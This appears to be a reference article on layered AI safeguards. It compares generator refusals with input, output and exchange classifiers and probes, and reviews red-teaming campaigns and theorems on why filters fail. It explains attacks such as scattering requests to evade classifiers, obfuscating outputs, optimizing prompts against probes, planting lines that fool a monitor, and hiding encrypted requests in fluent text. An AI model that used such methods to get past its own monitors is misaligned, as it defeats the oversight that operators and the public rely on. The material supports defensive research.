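# Attacking the generator versus attacking the monitor in layered AI defenses

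## How a guarded AI system works and where it can be attacked

A guarded AI system is a language model that an operator runs with separate checks on what users send and what the model returns. The model that writes the answer or takes the action is the generator. Developers train generators to refuse harmful requests, so the generator is also a defense. A monitor is any check outside the generator's own decision to answer that can block, stop or escalate an exchange. Many monitors are also AI models, usually smaller ones that only classify text as harmful or harmless. Each defense, including the generator's refusals, is a layer, and the layers an operator runs together form a stack.

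Large developers describe their own products in much the same terms. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published before releasing a model with strong hacking skills, lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after the fact. Anthropic gives a similar list for Claude Fable 5 and adds access controls.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting such a system that gets past its defenses. Some jailbreaks attack the generator and others attack the monitors, and a fix for one kind may do nothing against the other. Developers therefore have to choose where to put their effort, and researchers disagree about where it should go.

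### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a guarded chat product, the text goes first to an input classifier, a monitor that reads only the request. If the classifier blocks it, the generator never runs. The request can include much more than the typed message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on that model also cover stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

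If the request gets through, the generator either refuses or starts to answer. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak monitors by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts them partly by whether they act before, during or after this step. An output classifier reads only the answer, and can start before the answer is complete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built one for Anthropic's models that updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the earlier system's two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then keeps rechecking the answer against the request as the generator writes it.

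A probe is a small classifier that takes the generator's activations as input, instead of text, and outputs a score. Activations are the internal numbers that the generator computes as it processes each token. The generator produces them anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. OpenAI added monitors of this kind, called "activation classifiers", to two of its GPT-5.6 models, where they check for sensitive subjects and can intervene.

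A monitor's flag can trigger responses other than refusal. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe screened all traffic and sent suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A first monitor that can only escalate can therefore flag many harmless exchanges with little effect on users. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked Fable 5 request goes by default to a less capable model, which answers instead. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions can pause an agent's task until the user has reviewed it.

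The last stage, delivery, can also fail. During a bug-bounty program that Sharma and colleagues ran on their first prototype, one participant appeared to beat the whole system because of an implementation error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software could still deliver up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### Scores, thresholds and false refusals

Monitors of this kind return a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, because harmless text about alarming subjects tends to get middling or high scores. A legitimate request that the system blocks or declines is called a false refusal.

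Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a small open generator with and without Jev in front of it. Jev is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies. The test used 720 prompts that two benchmarks label harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The generator alone answered 527 of the harmful-labeled prompts and declined 3 of the harmless ones. With Jev blocking at a score of 0.9, the system answered 47 harmful-labeled prompts and declined 4 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it answered 17 and declined 27.

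Those last two settings differ only in the threshold. The stricter one stopped 30 more harmful-labeled answers but caused 23 more false refusals. One wrongly refused prompt was a question about how to choke an opponent in judo, which scored 0.88. The benchmark's designers picked the harmless prompts to be confusing, so false refusals would be less common in ordinary traffic than these figures suggest.

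Operators often set a limit on false refusals first, then choose the settings that give the best detection within it. For a later version of their system, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds. They kept the one that detected the most jailbreaks while adding no more than half a percentage point of refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The combination also had to stay within separate caps on two other sets of prompts.

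Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a more cautious choice. The company set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger even on requests it knew were probably benign, and made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary will probably receive something harmless.

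Moving a classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for another, but a better classifier can reduce both. The prototype in the bug-bounty program refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat site, while the later version raised refusals there by 0.38 percentage points. Recalibrated thresholds account for only part of that difference, because the team also expanded the training data and wrote new rules covering a different range of subjects. Anthropic made a similar change in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement gives no matching figure for missed harmful requests, only a statement that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

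### When an attack succeeds

An attacker has to clear every layer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the system as a filter, then a model, then another filter. They count a jailbreak as successful only if both filters pass the exchange and the text that arrives is harmful. Wang and colleagues set an equivalent condition for a single monitor. In terms of probability:

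P(success) = P(comply) × P(pass | comply)

Here "comply" means the generator produces the harmful content, or would if the request reached it, and "pass" means no monitor blocks the exchange. The vertical bar means "given".

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer through the whole system. Some studies count harmful goals instead of attempts and allow several tries at each goal, which gives higher figures. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

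An attack's success rate against one layer can't be used as its success rate against the whole system. In one of the tests by Xin and colleagues, an attack on the open model Llama 3.1 8B passed OpenAI's moderation filter on both input and output 25% of the time. Without the filter, the same attack drew harmful content from the model on only 5% of goals, so it could have succeeded on at most 5% with the filter in place.

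The pass rate in the formula has to be conditional on the generator complying, because monitors only matter on those attempts, and those attempts are not a random sample. Suppose that out of 100 attempts the generator complies with 40 and the monitors pass 10. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.10 predicts four successes, but the actual number could be anywhere from zero, if the generator refused all ten attempts that passed, to ten, if it complied with all of them.

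With prompts that nobody has tuned against the system, the simple multiplication may come close. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev let through 22 of the 720 harmful-labeled prompts, and the generator on its own answered 73.2% of them all. If the two rates were unrelated, about 16 prompts would have cleared both layers; Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted 17. (Their count covers every answer that was not a refusal. When one of them read 40 of the unfiltered answers, 34 were actually harmful.)

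An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defense in place, keeping only the prompts that both draw an answer and get past the monitors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe that separated harmful from benign prompts well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It blocked none of the prompts that their attack had optimized, because the optimization moved the prompts' scores into the range the probe gave to benign text. A detection rate from an ordinary test set is therefore weak evidence about P(pass | comply) under attack.

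Likewise, in a stack of several monitors, an extra monitor helps only by catching harmful answers that the others miss, which depends on how correlated their errors are. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a prompt tuned to beat one defense may fail against the next, and that the layers change what an attacker can do, so a developer can measure the risk the operator faces only by attacking the assembled stack, not by attacking each layer separately and combining the results.

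Attacks also differ in how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a dangerous scientific project involves many steps, and a novice would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. Anthropic separates universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behavior, and from minor ones, which unlock only content within the safety margin. Two systems with the same attack success rate can therefore carry quite different risks, depending on whether the successes come from one reusable method or from isolated attacks that happened to work.

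### Two kinds of attack

A generator-side attack steers the generator into producing harmful output whose meaning the monitor fails to recognize. A monitor-side attack exploits the monitor's own errors to change its verdict, even though the harmful meaning is readable.

Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of generator-side attack on the older Constitutional Classifiers, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent context, and the generator reassembled them after the input classifier had let the text through. In output obfuscation attacks, the generator disguised its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without seeing the request.

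Disguise makes the generator less accurate because it has to do two jobs at once. The team tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap worried the team because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

An attack on the monitor can succeed without degrading the answer. The harmful content can appear in plain words as long as something else in the exchange pushes the monitor's score below the threshold. In the attack on Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe, for example, the harmful request stayed in the prompt as written, and only the sentences around it changed.

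A monitor can let a harmful answer through because it lacked information or because the attack exploited the monitor itself, and the outcome alone doesn't show which happened. This reference's own test for telling them apart is to leave the attack text in place and give the monitor the full context and a plain statement of what the answer means. If the verdict becomes correct, the monitor lacked information, and if it stays wrong, the attack exploited the monitor itself.

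Suppose an AI office assistant has to keep Maya's surprise birthday party secret from her, and a monitor blocks any answer from its generator that would reveal the party. In a generator-side attack, Maya gets the generator to discuss the party in code, as a dentist's appointment at seven on Friday. The monitor reads only the answer about the dentist's appointment and lets it through. It would block the answer if it were given the whole conversation and a note that the appointment is the party.

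Now suppose the answer states outright that there is a party for Maya on Friday, but Maya has discovered that the monitor passes nearly anything formatted as a calendar entry. More context wouldn't help, because the monitor already had the information it needed and still got the verdict wrong, so the attack was monitor-side.

In a mixed case, Maya gets the generator to state the secret plainly and add a line, aimed at the monitor, claiming that the organizers have approved the message. If the monitor still passes the answer once it has the context and the plain meaning, the attack counts as monitor-side under the test, even though Maya never interacted with the monitor directly. A developer could fix the weakness at either layer, by training the generator not to write such lines or the monitor to disregard them.

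The test is rough because an added explanation might outweigh a weak attack on the monitor, making the attack look like a problem of missing context. The test is also awkward to apply to probes. They don't read text, so someone would have to run the explained version through the generator and score the new activations.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, and each row describes the same system.

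| Attempt | Generator complies | Monitors pass, given compliance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Generator-side attack | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Monitor-side attack | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |

The generator-side attack lowers compliance, because a scrambled task is harder to carry out and some attempts fail, but it more than compensates by raising the pass rate twelvefold. Its answers, however, are perhaps half as useful, a loss of the same order as the one Cunningham and colleagues measured. Counting them at half value reduces its success rate of 0.15 to an effective 0.075. The monitor-side attack has a success rate of 0.175 and leaves its answers intact, so it is the better choice here, though the numbers are invented and the margin is too small to be conclusive. If the monitors passed only a fifth of its answers, its success rate would drop to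 0.07 and the generator-side attack would be better.

Halving either the generator's compliance or the pass rate in any row halves the attack success rate, so the formula alone doesn't show which layer to strengthen. That depends on which of the two a developer can lower without causing too many false refusals, and keep low once attackers adapt.

There are three views on whether to rely more on the generator or the monitor. The first relies mainly on separate classifiers, because a developer can retrain them without changing the generator. The second holds that the generator must make its own safety judgments, because a monitor may never recover what a disguised answer means. The third does not rank the layers and considers only how well the whole stack withstands attack. These views differ on how much of the generator's output a monitor can interpret, how easily an attacker can fool the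 monitor, and whether the layers tend to fail together.

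## The case for relying on separate classifiers

A generator has to write code, hold conversations and answer questions on almost any subject. A developer who wants it to refuse differently has to retrain it, then check that nothing else got worse. A classifier has only one job, so the developer can train it on a single kind of harm, set its threshold to meet a limit on false refusals, test it on recorded attacks to see which ones it catches, and replace it without changing the generator. On the first view, developers should rely mainly on classifiers to block attacks because of these practical advantages.

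Sharma and colleagues, safeguards researchers at Anthropic, have made this case in the most detail. The usual way to harden a generator is to collect prompts that got past it and train it to refuse them. In their early experiments, this training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. They also point out that generators trained this way remained open to several known universal jailbreaks. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model often leave some of it behind, and a developer who filters that knowledge out of the training data can't easily adjust the choice later. But when the team found a weakness in their classifiers, they could fix it quickly by automatically generating new training examples.

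None of these researchers proposes dropping the generator's refusals. They claim that extra effort improves safety more when developers put it into the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues expect deployed systems to need other defenses as well, such as fast patching of newly reported jailbreaks.

### From written rules to a working classifier

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in January 2025, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Half of it describes harmful content and the other half harmless content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful half covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals, while the harmless half covers high-school chemistry, common medicines, cooking and many other everyday subjects. The team considers the harmless half essential for limiting false refusals.

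The team then used a language model to turn the rules into training data. The model was "helpful-only", meaning its developer had trained it to be useful but not to refuse. It wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed examples in which the first had refused anyway.

The team then created variations of these examples that kept their meaning, a step called augmentation. It translated and paraphrased the examples, wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, and combined several of these changes. A separate automated process generated new attacks, including some that unfold over many turns. The team also added ordinary, harmless requests from outside contractors so that the classifiers would not learn to flag everything unusual.

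The input classifier is a language model that the team fine-tuned to read the whole input and judge whether it is harmful. It also has to protect the output classifier, which never sees the request, so the team trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the generator and requests for answers that nobody could understand without having read the request.

The output classifier has a harder job because it has to score an answer that isn't finished. After each token it estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes this loss:

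L = λ × L(next token) + Σ L(y, p(harmful | first k tokens)), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The sum penalizes wrong estimates at every position, with larger penalties for more confident errors. The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It acts as a regularizer, discouraging the model from fitting the harm labels too narrowly.

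In use, the classifier ends an answer for good after a single high score, so its decision depends on the highest score so far. Training on that running maximum would match how the classifier operates, but then only one token in each answer would affect the update, and training can become unstable. The team therefore began by training on each token's separate score and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

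If a classifier stops an answer too late, the user has already read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested their later, improved system on 10,000 answers produced by jailbreak attempts, and it blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer that only the output classifier caught, they cut the text at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold and checked what a user would already have read for harm. The visible part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. These leaks add roughly a third to the 3.3% of attempts that the system missed outright.

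Performance generally improved when the team used a larger classifier, more training data or more kinds of augmentation. This fits the first view, since a developer can make all three changes without modifying the generator.

### The first red-teaming campaign

Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues ran their red-teaming campaign as a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. The target was a prototype whose generator and two classifiers were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively participated.

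Participants received a description of the system's architecture and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions its method got the system to answer. A grading model scored each answer against a checklist drawn from the helpful-only model's answers, and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's answer.

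The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, although nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

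Most of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent. Others elicited very long answers that earned checklist points because of their length. None of the successes used well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on unguarded models even when the harmful intent is plain.

That is a good result against people who knew how the system worked and had money at stake. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system can prevent every jailbreak by refusing everything, so the campaign alone can't show that the classifiers were good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Participants also earned their payout once their answers reached half detail, so they had little reason to push a successful attack further.

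Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate how much this partial success would help a real attacker. They imagined a project with 50 steps, all of which must work. A step works 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half detail. An attacker as good as the best participant gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, so a step works 77% of the time on average. The chance that all 50 steps work is then about two in a million, compared with roughly 8% for someone with an unguarded model. By this calculation, the person with the unguarded model is about 36,000 times as likely to succeed. The median in the team's simulation is closer to 100,000 times.

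Nearly all of that gap comes from assuming that one failed step ends the project. Real attackers can notice a failure and ask again, and the gap shrinks as the number of steps they can repeat grows. The team acknowledges this and offers the model only as an illustration.

### A version with few false refusals

The later version had new rules, more training data, recalibrated thresholds and classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. It refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations, or about 19 more of the 5,000 in the team's sample. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the generator.

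The team tested this version on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques kept out of the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the generator alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers in place.

These numbers come from a narrower system than the prototype, with rules that covered only chemical weapons, and refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. When the team applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Human red teamers also did not attack the low-refusal version in the study. In early 2025, Anthropic had a prototype that had withstood determined human attackers and a separate system with a refusal rate customers could tolerate, but it had not yet shown that one system could do both.

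### Did the classifiers do the work?

The most direct evidence for the first view comes from Sharma and colleagues, who compared layers of defense. They ran a random tenth of the bug bounty prompts through four configurations and counted how often an answer contained at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Generator without safety training | about 16% |
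| Generator with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, plus an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, plus input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training removed about one in eight successful attacks, and the two classifiers together removed 96% of the rest. In the earlier formula, P(comply) was 0.14 and P(pass | comply) was about 0.036.

The prompts came from people attacking a system that already had classifiers, which affects every row. A generator without safety training should answer nearly anything, yet it gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Requests softened enough to pass a classifier probably also give the generator less to refuse. The fall from 16% to 14% with safety training may therefore understate its effect on blunt requests.

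The two lower rows have a different problem. A random sample of everything participants typed includes many prompts that failed, often because the prototype's classifiers blocked them. Running those prompts through the same classifiers again mostly repeats that outcome. Nobody wrote prompts specifically to beat the generator alone, so the 14% does not measure what an adaptive attacker would achieve against it. A fair comparison would give attackers time to adapt to each configuration separately.

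The automated test of the later version partly answers this objection. Its prompts came from published jailbreaks, ciphers, translation and rewording, and the team kept only those that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Safety training stopped 14% of them, close to the one in eight from the bug bounty, even though the two sets of prompts had quite different origins. The first view therefore has decent support for the generators Anthropic was running in 2024, but less as a general rule, because a developer could train a generator to refuse more effectively.

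The comparison also lacks a configuration with both classifiers around a generator that has no safety training, so the data don't show how much the generator's refusals contribute once the classifiers are running. If the classifiers let through the same share of harmful answers from that generator, the success rate would be about 0.57%, barely worse than 0.5%. The rate could be much higher if refusals catch the attacks that the classifiers miss.

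In later work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues compare classifier systems that guarded different generators. They justify the comparison by citing the 2025 study as evidence that a system's overall robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

### A cheaper successor

Their January 2026 paper reports on four systems, each tested by human red teamers. The first is their version of the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second replaces both with one exchange classifier, which can catch answers that look harmless unless read alongside the request. That change increased compute by half, because a larger model had to read every answer.

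The third system, a two-stage cascade, reduces compute further. A small first classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier roughly three times its size, which decides whether to block them. The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had recorded. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on every exchange.

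In the fourth system, a probe handles that first stage with almost no extra compute. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the larger classifier's score, weighted 0.45. The two tend to make somewhat different mistakes.

The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to the first. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

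| System | Generator | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

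The final system uses about a twenty-eighth as much compute as the first, a large saving that doesn't depend on any attacker's luck. Its refusal rate is well below the 2025 figure of 0.38 points, but the team's own baseline of 0.073% is a better comparison, and the two systems just before the final one refused slightly less. The final system's rate was measured over a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking any of it.

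The last row also fills the gap from 2025 by giving the refusal rate and red-teaming results for the same system. It refused only 0.05% of traffic, and red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding one method that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail.

### How much the vulnerability counts can bear

Cunningham and colleagues rank the four systems by vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The rate falls from 0.0187 for the first system to 0.0089 and 0.0088 for the next two, and to 0.0051 for the last, which they describe as the most robust.

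The counts behind these rates are small, and no single comparison with the older design is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Red teamers found 15 vulnerabilities in the two systems, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If it were no better than the older pair, it would account for between three and four of the vulnerabilities on average, and for two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance (a one-sided p-value of 0.25). The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the final system.

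The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one (p-value about 0.045). This is mild evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it doesn't show how they rank against each other. The test also treats every query as an independent try, when in practice one person often sends many variants of the same attack.

Conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, the team raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave red teamers the old questions with their grading checklists. Better information and a larger prize should have helped the attackers, which would make the low rates more impressive. But smaller rewards for partial attacks could have discouraged people from reporting methods that answered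 six or seven questions, and these count as high-risk vulnerabilities. Access also no longer used up participants' credits, so they may have sent more careless queries, which would lower the rate without making the system safer. The generators differed too. The argument that this hardly matters rests on the layer comparison discussed above.

Attacks that answered all eight questions are rarer but more informative. Red teamers found four against the older design, each reaching half detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack in the bounty program answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than half detail.

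According to a footnote, expert red teamers working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. When a bounty program finds no universal jailbreak, that result depends on who took part and how long they spent, and a better-equipped attacker may still find one. The same caution applies to the final system, which received about a third as many queries.

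### Classifiers around current models

Anthropic has since built its most capable products around this separation. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its outputs. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which vetted organizations could use. It kept this arrangement in November, explaining in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards are the reason it can offer Fable to everyone. A developer relying on trained refusals would have to maintain two different generators to do the same.

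These classifiers are very effective on ordinary tests. According to Anthropic, they catch cybersecurity work so reliably that Fable 5 scores about the same on such tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when a classifier fires. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Because those techniques were already public, the result is little evidence of how the classifiers would fare against an attacker who adapts. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

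The claim that classifiers are quick to fix was tested in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it mentioned no change to the generator. The figure covers only that technique, and the fix made the system flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

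Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them gives an unusually clear measure of how much those safeguards hinder legitimate users. A developer writing as paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Paddo adds that in the attack evaluations published with the models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Handing a suspicious request to a weaker generator limits what an attacker can gain, but that generator still has to withstand the attack.

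Anthropic has been reducing these drawbacks through updates, including the August rewrite of Fable 5's biology classifier. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If that is right, the earlier classifiers were blocking many requests with no gain in safety.

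OpenAI does not put classifiers first in the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists much the same layers as its *Path to Astra*, plus sandboxing (running a model where it can't affect outside systems).

Some of the best recent evidence for the first view nevertheless comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested the OpenAI model with the company's biology classifiers on and off. One benchmark consists of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' screening. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some of the other cases it swapped in a harmless sequence before helping, so not every answer was as dangerous as the request. Every version with production safeguards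 refused 100% of the requests, so the classifiers fully made up for the model's lost refusals on this task.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. With the classifiers still off, the updated generator refused every request. A developer can evidently restore a generator's refusals within about a week, at least for undisguised requests, so the two layers may differ less in speed of repair than the case for separate classifiers assumes. SecureBio concludes that the generator's refusals still matter, because attackers can get past classifiers and because developers switch them off for trusted customers. Those customers then depend on the generator's own refusals.

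## The case that the generator must judge for itself

A generator has to work out what a request means before it can give a useful answer. When Maya gets the office assistant to discuss her party as a dentist's appointment, the monitor detects only an appointment, but the generator has to track what the appointment stands for. On the second view, the model that best understands a request should decide whether to answer it. To save money, operators give a filter far less computing power than the generator to work out the same meaning, so the filter will always miss some harmful requests.

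The most rigorous support for this view comes from cryptographers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that no fast outside filter can work for some models, and conclude that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, is a co-author.

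### A request that a fast filter cannot find

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until later. Solving one takes a fixed number of steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. In the original version, the puzzle is a pair of numbers, r and n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and continues in this way t times:

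solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's maker knows p and q, and so can take a shortcut by replacing the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and ends at 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the maker still needs only a moment, while the solver needs as long as the maker chose. Cryptographers widely assume that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but nobody has proved it.

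Ball and colleagues' main theorem applies this to a filter that reads prompts. It assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter runs for much less time than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs for time t and the filter for t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is one half, the filter gets 1,000 steps when the model takes a million. The theorem also assumes that there are many possible innocent prompts and that the filter must let nearly all of them through. Under these conditions, the researchers construct a model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no such filter can tell them apart from innocent ones.

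The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as random bits. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker has a language model write an innocent prompt, perhaps asking for a poem, but supplies the disguised bits in place of the random numbers. The prompt still reads as fluent, ordinary text. The constructed model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

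A single word may not reveal which bits produced it. If a word has a probability of 3/4, three of the four possible two-bit values lead to it, and the attacker could have used any of the three. The method carries this leftover randomness into the choice of later words, so that the whole text eventually determines every bit.

A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look random, so the prompt looks like any other. If a fast filter could spot these prompts, it could also quickly tell puzzles from random numbers, which is assumed to be impossible. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret. If they do share one, or if the model publishes an encryption key, Ball and colleagues prove that even filters with more computing power than the model can't spot the prompts.

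After the constructed model decrypts the request, it handles it exactly as if the user had typed it unencrypted. A generator that refused at that point would defeat the attack. This is the best argument for placing the judgment in the generator, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can train a generator to refuse reliably.

### Harm that only the world can reveal

A filter on answers has more information than a filter on prompts. In the version of the theorem that covers it, the filter sees both the prompt and the answer, and may have more computing power than the generator. Ball and colleagues point out that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their result is about harm that is hard to recognize, and their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding clients with certain characteristics.

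They represent this kind of harm with an oracle, a function that scores every output, with zero meaning harmless and higher numbers meaning greater harm. The oracle represents what happens when someone acts on the output, and neither the generator nor the filter can use it while the system is running. They prove that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and an oracle, such that the oracle scores the second model's answers to harmful prompts as harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the first model's. They again hide a message in the choice of words, this time behind a puzzle that would take any efficient filter too long to solve, and define the oracle as a function that solves the puzzle and scores the message.

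This is a legitimate way to prove that hard cases exist, but it limits what the theorem implies about misuse, because a user who wanted the hidden message would have to solve the same puzzle. The theorem therefore applies better to harm that emerges slowly from acting on advice than to instructions that a user reads and follows the same day. A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), states the condition more practically: an output filter fails if it has less computing power than whoever uses the output. It also extends the results to filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them.

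### Undecidable programs and answers that combine

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that filtering by meaning can't be fully reliable. Part of their argument concerns code. An operator may want to block programs that would do harm when run, but no method can always identify them correctly. By Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. Suppose a program searches for a solution to an equation that nobody has solved, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To classify the program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the equation has a solution.

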